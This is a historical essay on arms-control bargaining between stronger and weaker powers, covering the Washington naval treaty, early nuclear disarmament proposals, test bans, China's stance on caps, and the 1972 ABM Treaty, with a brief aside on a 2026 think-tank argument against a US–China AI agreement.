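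American officials thought that inspection visits would reveal more than the United States would learn from them, and in particular that Japan might learn too much about gaps in the defences of the Philippines. If the Washington treaty had required visits to bases, the chance to gain this information would have given Japan, the weaker naval power, another reason to sign, but it would have given the United States a reason to refuse.

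### From Washington to withdrawal

Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923, and support for the treaty within the navy weakened without him. Six months before his death, Japan had adopted a new defence policy shaped by Katō Kanji, by then vice-chief of the naval staff. The policy named the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy and described a clash as inevitable sooner or later.

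The Japanese navy concentrated on what the treaty did not limit. It planned to use large submarines to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and it trained to fight at night to make up for its smaller numbers. In August 1927, a double collision involving four warships during a night exercise caused 120 casualties. Japan and Britain both built cruisers faster than the United States. At a conference in Geneva that summer, the three countries tried to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the talks failed because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Before the conference, an American admiral had warned the Japanese that his country could use its unlimited wealth to impose the 10:6 ratio through a naval race.

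In September 1928 a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō still considered the Washington treaty advantageous on the whole. It argued that Japan was so far behind Britain and the United States in national strength that keeping them "tied down" to a 10:10:6 ratio in capital ships was worth accepting a smaller quota. The committee was writing for internal use, with no foreign audience to impress, and its argument rested almost entirely on the wish to constrain stronger rivals.

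The same committee insisted on 70 per cent in the smaller classes, where Japan had done well without limits. Asada relates that by the London conference of 1930, Katō Kanji could say that Japan had 74 per cent of American strength in these auxiliary ships and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers, and he asked why it should now accept less. Cruisers had partly tested his argument from 1921, and the result gave it some support. Without a limit, Japan had closed much of the gap because the United States chose not to build. But cruisers cost far less than battleships, so the result doesn't show that Japan could have kept up in capital ships. It also depended on American restraint, which was running out by 1929, when Congress authorised 15 more cruisers.

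At the London conference of 1930, Japan's delegates settled for a little under 70 per cent of American tonnage in auxiliary ships overall. They accepted 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, but the United States promised not to complete three of its own before 1936. They also accepted parity in submarines at 52,700 tons. The naval staff had wanted a firm 70 per cent in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines, but Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled it with the Emperor's encouragement.

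The London limits restricted Japan more than one would expect from the ratios. A ceiling restrains a state that has reached it, and the United States was so far below its own that, according to Buckley, reaching it would cost more than a billion dollars. Hughes's successors had persuaded Britain and Japan to halt much of their naval building while the United States caught up. If Japan stayed in the treaty, its position in cruisers would now decline.

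Within months the treaty's opponents were stronger than its supporters. In July 1930 Japan's Supreme Military Council declared that the navy opposed keeping the London treaty beyond 1936. That November a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound. Ōsumi Mineo, who became navy minister in 1933, forced out many of the officers who had supported limits. Japan then demanded parity, and the Americans refused to go beyond the old ratios. In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

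### Whom did the limits hold back?

Bruce Berkowitz's *Calculated Risks* argues that the Washington limits restrained nobody, because no parliament would have paid for the ships. John H. Maurer, Goldstein's co-editor (not the Maurer who wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*), disputes this. After the war Britain stopped building capital ships, hoping that the United States would do the same, but American building continued. Two British attempts at a naval agreement failed in 1919, and by the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete.

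On this evidence, the treaty stopped a real arms race, though Congress might well have ended the American part of it later. It kept the United States from completing a very powerful battle fleet, and Japan from carrying out a programme that would have been ruinous to finish. The American navy's budget stayed at around $350 million a year throughout the 1920s. Some of the money that would have gone into battleships went into aircraft carriers and naval aviation.

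Both governments could reasonably think they had won, because each compared the treaty with a different alternative. Buckley compares the treaty's 60 per cent ratio with the 90 per cent that completed building programmes would have produced, and concludes that Hughes got a better ratio by not building than by building. Katō Tomosaburō compared the treaty with a naval race that Japan could not afford. In the 1920s Japan probably gained more security than it lost, because the ban on bases protected its home waters in exchange for limits it could accept.

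The end of the treaty favoured the United States. Japan was free to build, but so was the United States, which had far greater industrial resources. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent. The treaty had held Japan to a smaller fleet than the United States, but Katō Tomosaburō had signed it to avoid this kind of building race.

### The naval treaty as a warning about AI

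In 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, used this history to argue against a formal AI agreement with China. Its essay *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but warns against binding limits. According to the essay, the Washington treaty worked for about a decade, until Japan left and began building warships without restriction. The remaining members had by then organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The essay also cites the Soviet Union's secret violation of the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and attributes both failures to the difficulty of verification and how little a state loses by defecting.

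Part of this has support. Goldstein and Maurer themselves write that the naval limits kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. Buckley points out that shipyards shrank and skilled workers left after 1922, which made it more expensive to resume building. He also thinks the lack of verification procedures left room for violations, and that most of the serious ones came in the 1930s.

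The American navy stayed small because three administrations chose not to build up to the treaty limits. Buckley estimates that the country could have afforded to spend another $100 million or more a year. Japan also gave plenty of warning before it left. It announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits remained in force until the end of 1936.

Difficulty with verification does little to explain why the naval limits ended, since battleships were among the easiest weapons to count and Japan left openly. The R Street Institute acknowledges this difference between warships and AI when it says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is a serious objection to an AI treaty, but it is based on the nature of AI, and the naval case does little to support it. Japan, the weaker party, also lost a significant protection by leaving, since it gave up the only legal limit on American shipbuilding.

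## The Soviet Union and China as the weaker nuclear powers, 1946–2026

Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it fewer battleships than its rivals. The Soviet Union and China, which later trailed the United States in nuclear weapons, were less willing to accept such limits. The Soviet Union campaigned for a complete ban for a decade while refusing to admit inspectors, and in 1963 it signed a test ban that required no inspectors. China denounced that treaty and tested its first bomb a year later. It has since signed two nuclear treaties but has never agreed to cap its arsenal.

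The Soviet Union started a long way behind. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament coalition, gives these estimates of warheads:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Gap | Soviet total as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 364 | 1% |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 2,857 | 7% |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | 25,221 | 14% |

Another compilation, *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*, has the same Soviet figures but lower American ones, 299 in 1950 and 2,422 in 1955. In both compilations, the gap grew much larger while the Soviet share rose. This is the awkward middle case in the freeze arithmetic. The Soviet total then passed the American one between 1975 and 1980, so an early freeze would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. Nobody could have known in 1946 that it would catch up, but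 in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he clearly meant to try.

### Which came first, the ban or the inspectors?

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a three-page draft treaty to ban atomic weapons, which the United Nations catalogued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). The terms below come from Gromyko's draft and the text of Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

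| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A working system of control, with agreed punishments | A ban on making, storing or using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once the system works; no date | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Mines and plants | An international authority controls uranium and thorium, and runs all dangerous plants | No provision |
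| Inspection | The authority's staff have free access | No provision |
| Research on bombs | Only the authority may do it | No provision |
| Violations | International penalties that no veto can block | Each state passes its own criminal laws within six months |
| Duration | The authority takes over in stages | Unlimited |

The order of the steps determined which side would bear the risk if a plan broke down. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium deposits to foreign surveyors and given up research on the bomb while the United States still had its own. If the arrangement collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where Soviet mines and plants were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building one. If the Soviet Union broke its word, it could have become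 the only nuclear power in the world.

The risks were not quite equal. The United States would still have had scientists who knew how to make a bomb, and Gromyko's draft did not require it to dismantle its plants, so it could probably have rebuilt faster than the Soviet Union could have built its first. But Baruch's plan did commit the leading state to give up its monopoly eventually, which is more than the Washington naval treaty required of any state. From Moscow's point of view, the plan's weakness was that this commitment took effect only when the system of control was "adequate", and the United States would have had a large say in deciding when it was.

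Baruch insisted on removing the veto because he thought a state could stall in the Security Council while it built a bomb. He thought another country might need several years to make one from scratch. But his plan would have spread the authority's plants around the world, and he estimated that a government that seized one on its territory could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be automatic. The Soviet government could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations, so it saw automatic punishment as a way for a majority friendly to the United States to authorise action against it. Gromyko preferred that each nation deal with violators inside its own borders. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946, describes him repeating this position and Eelco van Kleffens, a Dutch delegate, replying with a list of earlier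 bans that had failed, including the one on poisoning wells.

The American position also had a military basis. The United States was demobilising its army quickly, and the Soviet Union had the larger force in Europe. According to the US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, Washington would not give up its atomic deterrent against those troops without adequate controls. Each government was asking the other to disarm first in the field where the other was ahead. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their land, sea and air forces by a third within a year, alongside a ban on atomic weapons. Because the cuts were proportional, the Soviet army would have kept its relative lead while the Americans lost their bombs.

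Soviet diplomats soon found it embarrassing to have nothing to offer on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, traces the change in the Soviet position to October 1946. That month Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were making the same criticism, and proposed adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

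By June 1947 the Soviet Union had a detailed scheme. An international commission would inspect mines and atomic plants periodically, weigh and analyse materials, and carry out special inspections when it suspected a violation. But states would keep their own plants, the inspection treaty would follow the ban on atomic weapons, and the commission could only recommend punishments to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. A proposal of January 1952 went further, with the ban and inspections starting at the same time. By then the Soviet position had moved a good distance from Gromyko's draft, although it is uncertain how much of it the Soviet government would have carried out.

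At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. According to the Wilson Center essay, Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its nuclear monopoly, so it made sense to attack Baruch's plan and offer a coherent alternative.

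The constraint motive can operate without a treaty. A public campaign against the bomb made it harder for an American president to threaten anyone with it, and did not limit the Soviet Union's own programme, which produced a successful test in August 1949. The campaign also suited the Soviet Union because the bomb was the only weapon in which it was behind. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) sees the same motive on the American side. He reads Baruch's plan as letting the United States keep its arsenal in return for a promise of eventual disarmament, while forbidding everyone else to acquire one. That is harsher than the plan's text, which has American bomb-making stop as soon as the control system works, but it is roughly how the plan looked from Moscow.

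### Eisenhower's offer of mutual overflights

In July 1955, when the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed banning nuclear weapons in stages under international control. In the meantime, he wanted the four powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He also accepted a Western proposal to limit the armed forces of the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million each. That limit would have required deep cuts in the Soviet army, so the Soviet position by then called for disarmament on both sides.

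President Dwight Eisenhower replied that no one had found an inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons had been eliminated. He then proposed that the two countries give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their whole territory from the air. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* reproduces the offer in full. It became known as the Open Skies proposal, and a 1992 agreement among many states adopted the name and part of the idea.

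The offer would have let either side build as many bombs and bombers as it liked, so the constraint motive gave the Soviet Union no reason to accept, and only the information motive remained. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader and the real decision-maker in the delegation, answered at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded his reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev thought overflights would merely let each intelligence service confirm the fragmentary information it already had, and would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. The example did not help Eisenhower's case, because such photographs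 would have been just as valuable to someone planning the next war.

Khrushchev's son Sergei explained the refusal many years later in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. Western governments inferred that the Soviet Union must be hiding something dangerous, but "the Soviets’ secret was that they had nothing to hide". His father feared that the West might be tempted to attack if it learned how weak the country was. Eisenhower had also given Khrushchev a brochure to show what aerial photography could do. One picture, taken from six miles up, showed a man in a lounge chair reading a newspaper. It impressed Khrushchev and convinced him to keep American aircraft out.

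A son's recollection is imperfect evidence of a leader's motives, but it fits the other evidence. With around 200 warheads against at least 2,400 American ones, the Soviet Union depended on the Americans not knowing exactly where its bombers were. Coe and Vaynman found the same conclusion in a top secret paper written for the American arms control agency in 1963: Soviet leaders worried mainly about the targets inspectors might find. According to the paper, their second worry was political, because inspectors would be a source of authority on Soviet soil that the government did not control.

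The United States had less to lose from inspection because so much about it was already public. In 1951 the CIA still estimated that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was poor. The CIA expected the United States to learn more than the Soviet Union about the other country's general condition and forces, because Soviet society was closed. The Soviet Union therefore could have learned from mutual inspection but refused it, which suggests that it cared more about avoiding exposure than about gaining information.

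Khrushchev also objected to the timing. That November Molotov said his government might consider aerial photography in the concluding stage of disarmament, after cuts and a nuclear ban. The Americans had offered in October to extend the flights to other countries, which would have included their own bases abroad, but this did not change the Soviet position. In a 1959 proposal, the Soviet Union openly acknowledged the trade-off between transparency and security and suggested increasing inspection in step with disarmament, so that there would be little left to attack by the time inspectors saw everything.

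Refusing Open Skies did not keep the Americans out for long. On 4 July 1956 a U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union for the first time, at a height no fighter or missile could reach. Khrushchev's son recalls that his father hated to protest because he felt the Americans must be laughing at Soviet impotence. A Soviet missile did not bring down a U-2 until the twenty-fourth flight, on 1 May 1960. By then the United States had got part of what it wanted from Open Skies without having to accept Soviet flights over America in return.

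Khrushchev had reasons to reject the unlimited flights Eisenhower had proposed. The 24 spy-plane missions flown over four years photographed far less than those flights would have, and the fear of attack had some basis. By September 1961 American spy planes and the first satellites had revealed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. During that month's crisis over Berlin, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, circulated a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces that depended on there being so few targets. Nobody carried it out, and most of those who saw it were appalled. But the plan is close to what the transparency–security trade-off predicts, since better information about a weak opponent had made an attack look more feasible.

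### The test ban without inspectors

Limits on nuclear tests were a more promising subject than limits on bombs. In January 1957 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to call for an end to testing, without mentioning inspection. According to a document circulated by the United Nations, it stopped its own tests unilaterally on 31 March 1958. It had just completed a series and the Americans were about to begin one, so it gave up little by stopping and put pressure on the United States. Maurer finds that the Eisenhower administration made a similar calculation, hoping a test ban would keep the Soviet Union from catching up in the data needed to make warheads small enough for missiles.

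The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally paused nuclear testing from late 1958 while they negotiated. The main difficulty was detecting underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that aircraft can collect outside the country responsible, but the tremor from a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of doubtful tremors. The Soviet Union answered that such visits should be voluntary, because compulsory ones would turn into espionage.

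By the early 1960s the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle, and the two sides were arguing over how many to allow. Khrushchev offered two or three a year. The Americans came down in steps from about twenty to seven, and the talks stalled there.

When the test-ban treaty failed, the negotiators were only four inspections a year apart, but the two sides still disagreed about what inspections were for. Suppose instruments picked up 50 doubtful tremors a year, one of them a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would reach the right one 14 per cent of the time with seven visits and 6 per cent of the time with three. Careful selection would improve both figures, and the risk of exposure might deter a cheat even if it fell well short of certainty. But an American senator who expected cheating would find little reassurance in either figure, and Khrushchev, who regarded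 the inspectors as spies, would still have to let them into Soviet territory three times a year under the lower one.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It avoided the problem of verifying a ban on underground tests by allowing them to continue. Each side could check compliance with its own instruments.

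Improved detection was only part of what made the 1963 test ban treaty acceptable. The Soviet Union had broken the testing pause in September 1961 with a large series of atmospheric tests, including the biggest explosion anyone has ever set off, and Maurer points out that the treaty came only after the Soviet Union had caught up in this kind of testing. By 1963 it was still behind by seven to one in warheads, but no longer clearly behind in atmospheric testing, which the treaty banned. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments, and it is hard to say how much each cause mattered. It does seem clear that Khrushchev could not have signed an equal limit on warheads while so far behind without giving up the attempt to catch up.

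The treaty did little to restrain the stronger rival. The United States moved its tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Its stockpile rose to about 31,000 warheads by 1965.

### China's objection in 1963

The treaty banning atmospheric tests let the Soviet Union keep its secrets, but it was much less convenient for China, which had not yet tested a bomb. The Soviet Union had promised China technical help in 1957, including a sample weapon, but it withdrew the promise in June 1959 and China carried on alone. Joining the treaty would have required China to conduct its first tests underground, which is harder and more expensive for a beginner.

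On 31 July 1963, before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was formally signed, the Chinese government denounced it as "a big fraud". It objected that the three nuclear powers could keep testing underground and keep making, storing and using their weapons, while everyone else lost the means to acquire any. It called instead for a world conference to ban and destroy nuclear weapons completely. Gromyko had based his 1946 draft on much the same argument, that limits should begin with the bombs that already existed. By 1963 the Soviet Union, still behind the United States but ahead of China, was agreeing to the kind of treaty it had once complained about.

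China's suspicion was well founded. President John F. Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development. Khrushchev did not take this up, but the test ban treaty partly served Kennedy's purpose by making Chinese testing illegitimate.

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, in the atmosphere. The same day it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and repeated its call for a world conference. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and never signed the 1963 treaty.

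### The two treaties China did sign

For more than twenty years, China attacked the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an instrument of superpower monopoly, but it joined in March 1992. The treaty divides its members into states that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 and states that did not. The first group may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no set numbers or deadline. The others give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. China belongs to the first group because it tested a bomb in 1964.

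Joining the treaty therefore limited China's own weapons very little. The treaty held back Japan and South Korea, two neighbours that could have built a bomb, and confirmed China as one of five recognised nuclear powers. Both rivals were weaker than China in nuclear weapons, so China's decision to join is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit it shared with the United States.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 constrained China because it bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so ending all testing at that point left China with far less data. China hurried through a last series of tests, the final one on 29 July 1996, and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

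This case is harder to explain if weaker states refuse limits that lock in their inferiority. China had probably learned enough from its last test series to build the warheads it wanted next, and the ban would also make it harder for the United States to develop new types. Pressure from other countries may have mattered as much, because by then nearly all of them wanted the treaty and China would have stood out by not joining.

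China fought hardest over inspection. Its negotiators did not want evidence from another country's spies or satellites to trigger a visit to a Chinese site, and they wanted a high threshold for approving visits. The final text lets a state use evidence from its own monitoring if it gathered that evidence lawfully, but at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must vote for each inspection. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is not in force.

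### Why China stays out of three-way limits

China has never agreed to a ceiling on its warheads or missiles. For most of its nuclear history, no one pressed it very hard, because it had so few. The figures below come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | China | Chinese total as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 5 | under 0.1% |
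| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 222 | 1% |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 235 | 3% |
| 2020 | 3,750 | 4,310 | 350 | 9% |

Tables of this kind differ in whether they count retired warheads, so the shares are rough. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) still called China's stockpile minuscule compared with the other two.

Between 1985 and 2020 the United States cut its arsenal by more than 19,000 warheads, while China added 128. Some of the American cuts came from treaties with Moscow and others were unilateral. China benefited from both without signing anything, admitting inspectors or forgoing any missiles. A weaker state has little reason to accept limits in return for cuts that a stronger rival will make anyway.

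China's official explanation rests on this difference in size. According to Petrovics's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), China has claimed that its forces are inferior to the American and Russian ones in number and quality, and that this exempts it from mutual caps. It holds that the two states with the largest arsenals have a special duty to make deep cuts first. When the first Trump administration pressed for a three-way treaty in 2020, China's top arms control official, Fu Cong, replied that China would be happy to join if the United States came down to China's level. On the figures above, the United States would have had to destroy nine in every ten of its warheads. In August 2025, after President Trump raised the idea again, China's foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to take part.

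China is still a weaker nuclear power than the United States, but the gap is narrowing. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, reports that China's arsenal is estimated to have doubled between 2020 and 2025. The usual estimate for 2025 is about 600 warheads, which is about a sixth of the American stockpile but more than Britain and France have together. *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* gives a projection of 1,500 by 2035. If the American total stayed at its 2020 level, China's arsenal would grow from 16 to 40 per cent of the American one between 2025 and 2035. A weaker state that expects to grow this much has a clear interest in avoiding a freeze, whether or not it also believes that the stronger powers should disarm first.

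A treaty could also set equal caps instead of freezing arsenals, and Petrovics recommends talks aimed at such caps on particular warheads and delivery systems. An equal cap near present American levels would give China a legal right to parity, which Japan sought in vain in 1934, and would let China build for years before reaching the limit. Such a cap would not lock in China's inferiority, so if inferiority were China's only objection, the proposal ought to interest it.

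China has a further reason to hold back from limits, because a small nuclear force survives an attack partly by being hard to find. To verify a cap on mobile missiles, China would have to tell the United States how many it has and let the Americans confirm where some of them are kept. Chinese officials have long argued that a state with few weapons should be open about its intentions but not its numbers. Khrushchev was in much the same position in 1955, although China is stronger now than the Soviet Union was then, and the United States already learns a great deal from satellites.

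Equal caps for the United States, Russia and China would also be a problem for the United States, because its two rivals together could have twice as many nuclear weapons as it does. Russia wants Britain and France included because they are American allies. A ceiling that reassures one of these governments tends to alarm another, and China can avoid the dispute by staying out of the talks.

American and Chinese officials held a round of arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, but China broke off the exchange the following July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In January 2026, Petrovics judged that Beijing still refused to engage. When the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired that February, the Chinese foreign ministry expressed regret but repeated that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Messmer found that no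 replacement was under negotiation by May.

China's absence was part of the reason for that loss. Messmer recalls that several Republicans wanted to let the treaty expire unless China also faced a limit, and Petrovics thinks China's growing arsenal makes even a deal between Washington and Moscow harder. A state that benefits from other countries' restraint can lose that benefit if its own arsenal grows so large that they want it limited too. Petrovics adds that American allies near China may build their own nuclear bombs if an arms race makes them doubt American protection.

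In 2024 China suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty against using nuclear weapons first. Bulganin made nearly the same offer at Geneva in 1955. Beijing still officially affirms its own no-first-use policy, though Petrovics writes that China has departed from it. Such a pledge suits a state with fewer weapons, which is less likely to win by striking first, and it requires no weapons counts or inspections. Without these, the stronger side has little means of knowing whether the promise would hold.

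### Separating the limit from the inspection

These governments plainly wanted the United States limited, and for long periods they accepted neither limits nor inspections themselves. The two refusals are easy to run together because most proposals contained both. A few did not:

| Proposal | What it would limit for the weaker state | Inspection on its territory | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch plan, 1946 | Soviet Union gives up its bomb programme | Extensive | Refused |
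| Mutual overflights, 1955 | Nothing | Extensive | Refused |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Soviet atmospheric tests, after a major series | None | Signed |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Chinese atmospheric tests, before the first bomb | None | Refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined 1992 | No number for China | None compulsory | Joined |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Chinese tests, after a final series | Possible, by vote of 30 out of 51 | Signed, not ratified |

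In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected a proposal for inspection that included no limit, so a limit cannot have been the obstacle. China's refusal in 1963 cannot be explained by fear of inspectors, because the limit it rejected came without inspection. An objection to either inspection or limits was therefore enough for a refusal. A proposal to a weaker state has to separately address its concerns about limiting its future strength and revealing its present weakness, because easing one concern does not ease the other.

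Timing did much to determine whether the Soviet Union and China accepted limits. The Soviet Union signed the partial test ban in 1963 and China signed the complete ban in 1996, each soon after finishing the tests it needed most. China opposed the 1963 ban, when it had not yet tested a weapon. The size of each country's arsenal relative to its rival's was a poorer guide, since China signed the complete ban with about one warhead for every 45 American ones.

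Soviet willingness to accept inspection depended more on what inspectors might find than on relative strength. Coe and Vaynman note that during talks on a freeze in the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union itself proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them. Americans sometimes proposed inspections that they would have thought unsafe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. The Soviet government did not agree to inspectors on its own territory until the late 1980s. By then it had more warheads than the United States, but it also had a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, so its greater strength may not have been the deciding factor. In 1959, it had accepted on-site inspection without much difficulty in Antarctica, where it had no missiles to hide.

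## Attempts to limit American missile defences and space weapons, 1969–2026

Moscow and Beijing resisted limits on their warheads for long periods, but both came to want limits on American missile defences. A missile defence tracks incoming warheads with radars or satellites and destroys them with interceptors. The United States signed a treaty limiting its defences in 1972, refused a tighter limit in 1986 and left the treaty in 2002. In 2025 it announced a much larger programme, part of it in orbit.

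### Why a leaky defence is still a threat

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 90. If the state attacks, 910 warheads get through and the defence has made little difference. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the state has only 100 left to fire back, and 10 get through. The same defence would stop every warhead from a state that had only 50, even without a first strike.

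A missile defence far too weak to stop a full attack may still stop retaliation from a country whose forces have already been hit. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig finds this reasoning on both the American and Soviet sides. In a 1983 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened retaliation.

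A state can respond to a rival's missile defence by building more missiles, adding decoys or building a defence of its own. Building a matching defence was harder for the Soviet Union, which had weaker electronics and computers than the United States. A ban on both sides' defences would mainly hold back the United States, which could build better ones, so it suited the motive of constraining a stronger rival.

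In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was making rapid progress on missile defences, while the US Congress was reluctant to pay for them. President Lyndon Johnson proposed limiting missile defences, partly to avoid an expensive race, but Moscow at first refused. Talks began only under Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon.

### The Pentagon's search for an advantage

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, initially wanted to build missile defences with few restrictions. Maurer's archival research for *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that they expected American manufacturing and computing to produce a far better system than any the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites across the country. That August the Senate split 50–50 over paying for its first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie.

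The vote made a treaty more attractive to them. By autumn they had concluded that Congress would not fund all twelve sites soon, so they began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted a low limit, because they thought missile defences were destabilising. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea at once.

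Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. A Senate debate that summer suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected only missile fields in the Midwest. In 1971 the Defense Department began to demand four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent most of a year on this demand and lowered it to two for one, while the Soviet side held out for equal numbers. The department then proposed putting short-range interceptors, thousands in all, beside every American missile silo, while still limiting the Soviet Union to its one site at Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

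The equal numbers in the final treaty obscure both this effort and what Laird and Packard got. The treaty permitted tests at agreed ranges, left research unrestricted and allowed either party to withdraw with six months' notice. A complete ban that covered testing would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep improving its technology until Congress was willing to pay for it.

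### The exchange of 1972

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, then usually called anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. These are the main limits, from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text of the ABM Treaty (1972) and the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

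| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, frozen | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors per site | 100 | 100 |

The treaty also banned missile defences covering either country's whole territory, and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1974 the two sides cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site defending Moscow, and the United States kept one defending a missile field.

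The United States was the weaker side in launchers. Its total of 1,710 was 73 per cent of the Soviet figure, a slightly better ratio than Japan had failed to get for its battleships in Washington. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently an American briefing paper, explains that this was acceptable because the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and could not launch its next class of missile submarine before 1978, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year.

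Eight new submarines a year, each with about 15 launchers (the average under the Soviet ceiling), could have carried 600 launchers after five years. The agreement let the Soviet Union add up to 210 launchers to its starting figure, and only if it dismantled the same number of older ones. The briefing paper argued that the real question was whether to stop the Soviet lead from growing. This is the follower's reasoning from the freeze arithmetic, applied to a follower that adds no launchers.

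The freeze left the United States free to compete where it was ahead. It limited the number of launchers, so either side could still fit several warheads to one missile and make the warheads more accurate. Maurer reports that Laird privately told Nixon the country could "still keep ahead" in this way under the agreement, at a very small price.

The Soviet Union accepted a limit on launchers, which it was building quickly, in exchange for a limit on missile defences, a technology in which it expected to fall behind. The American concession was smaller than it appears in the treaty, because Congress had already made a large defence unlikely.

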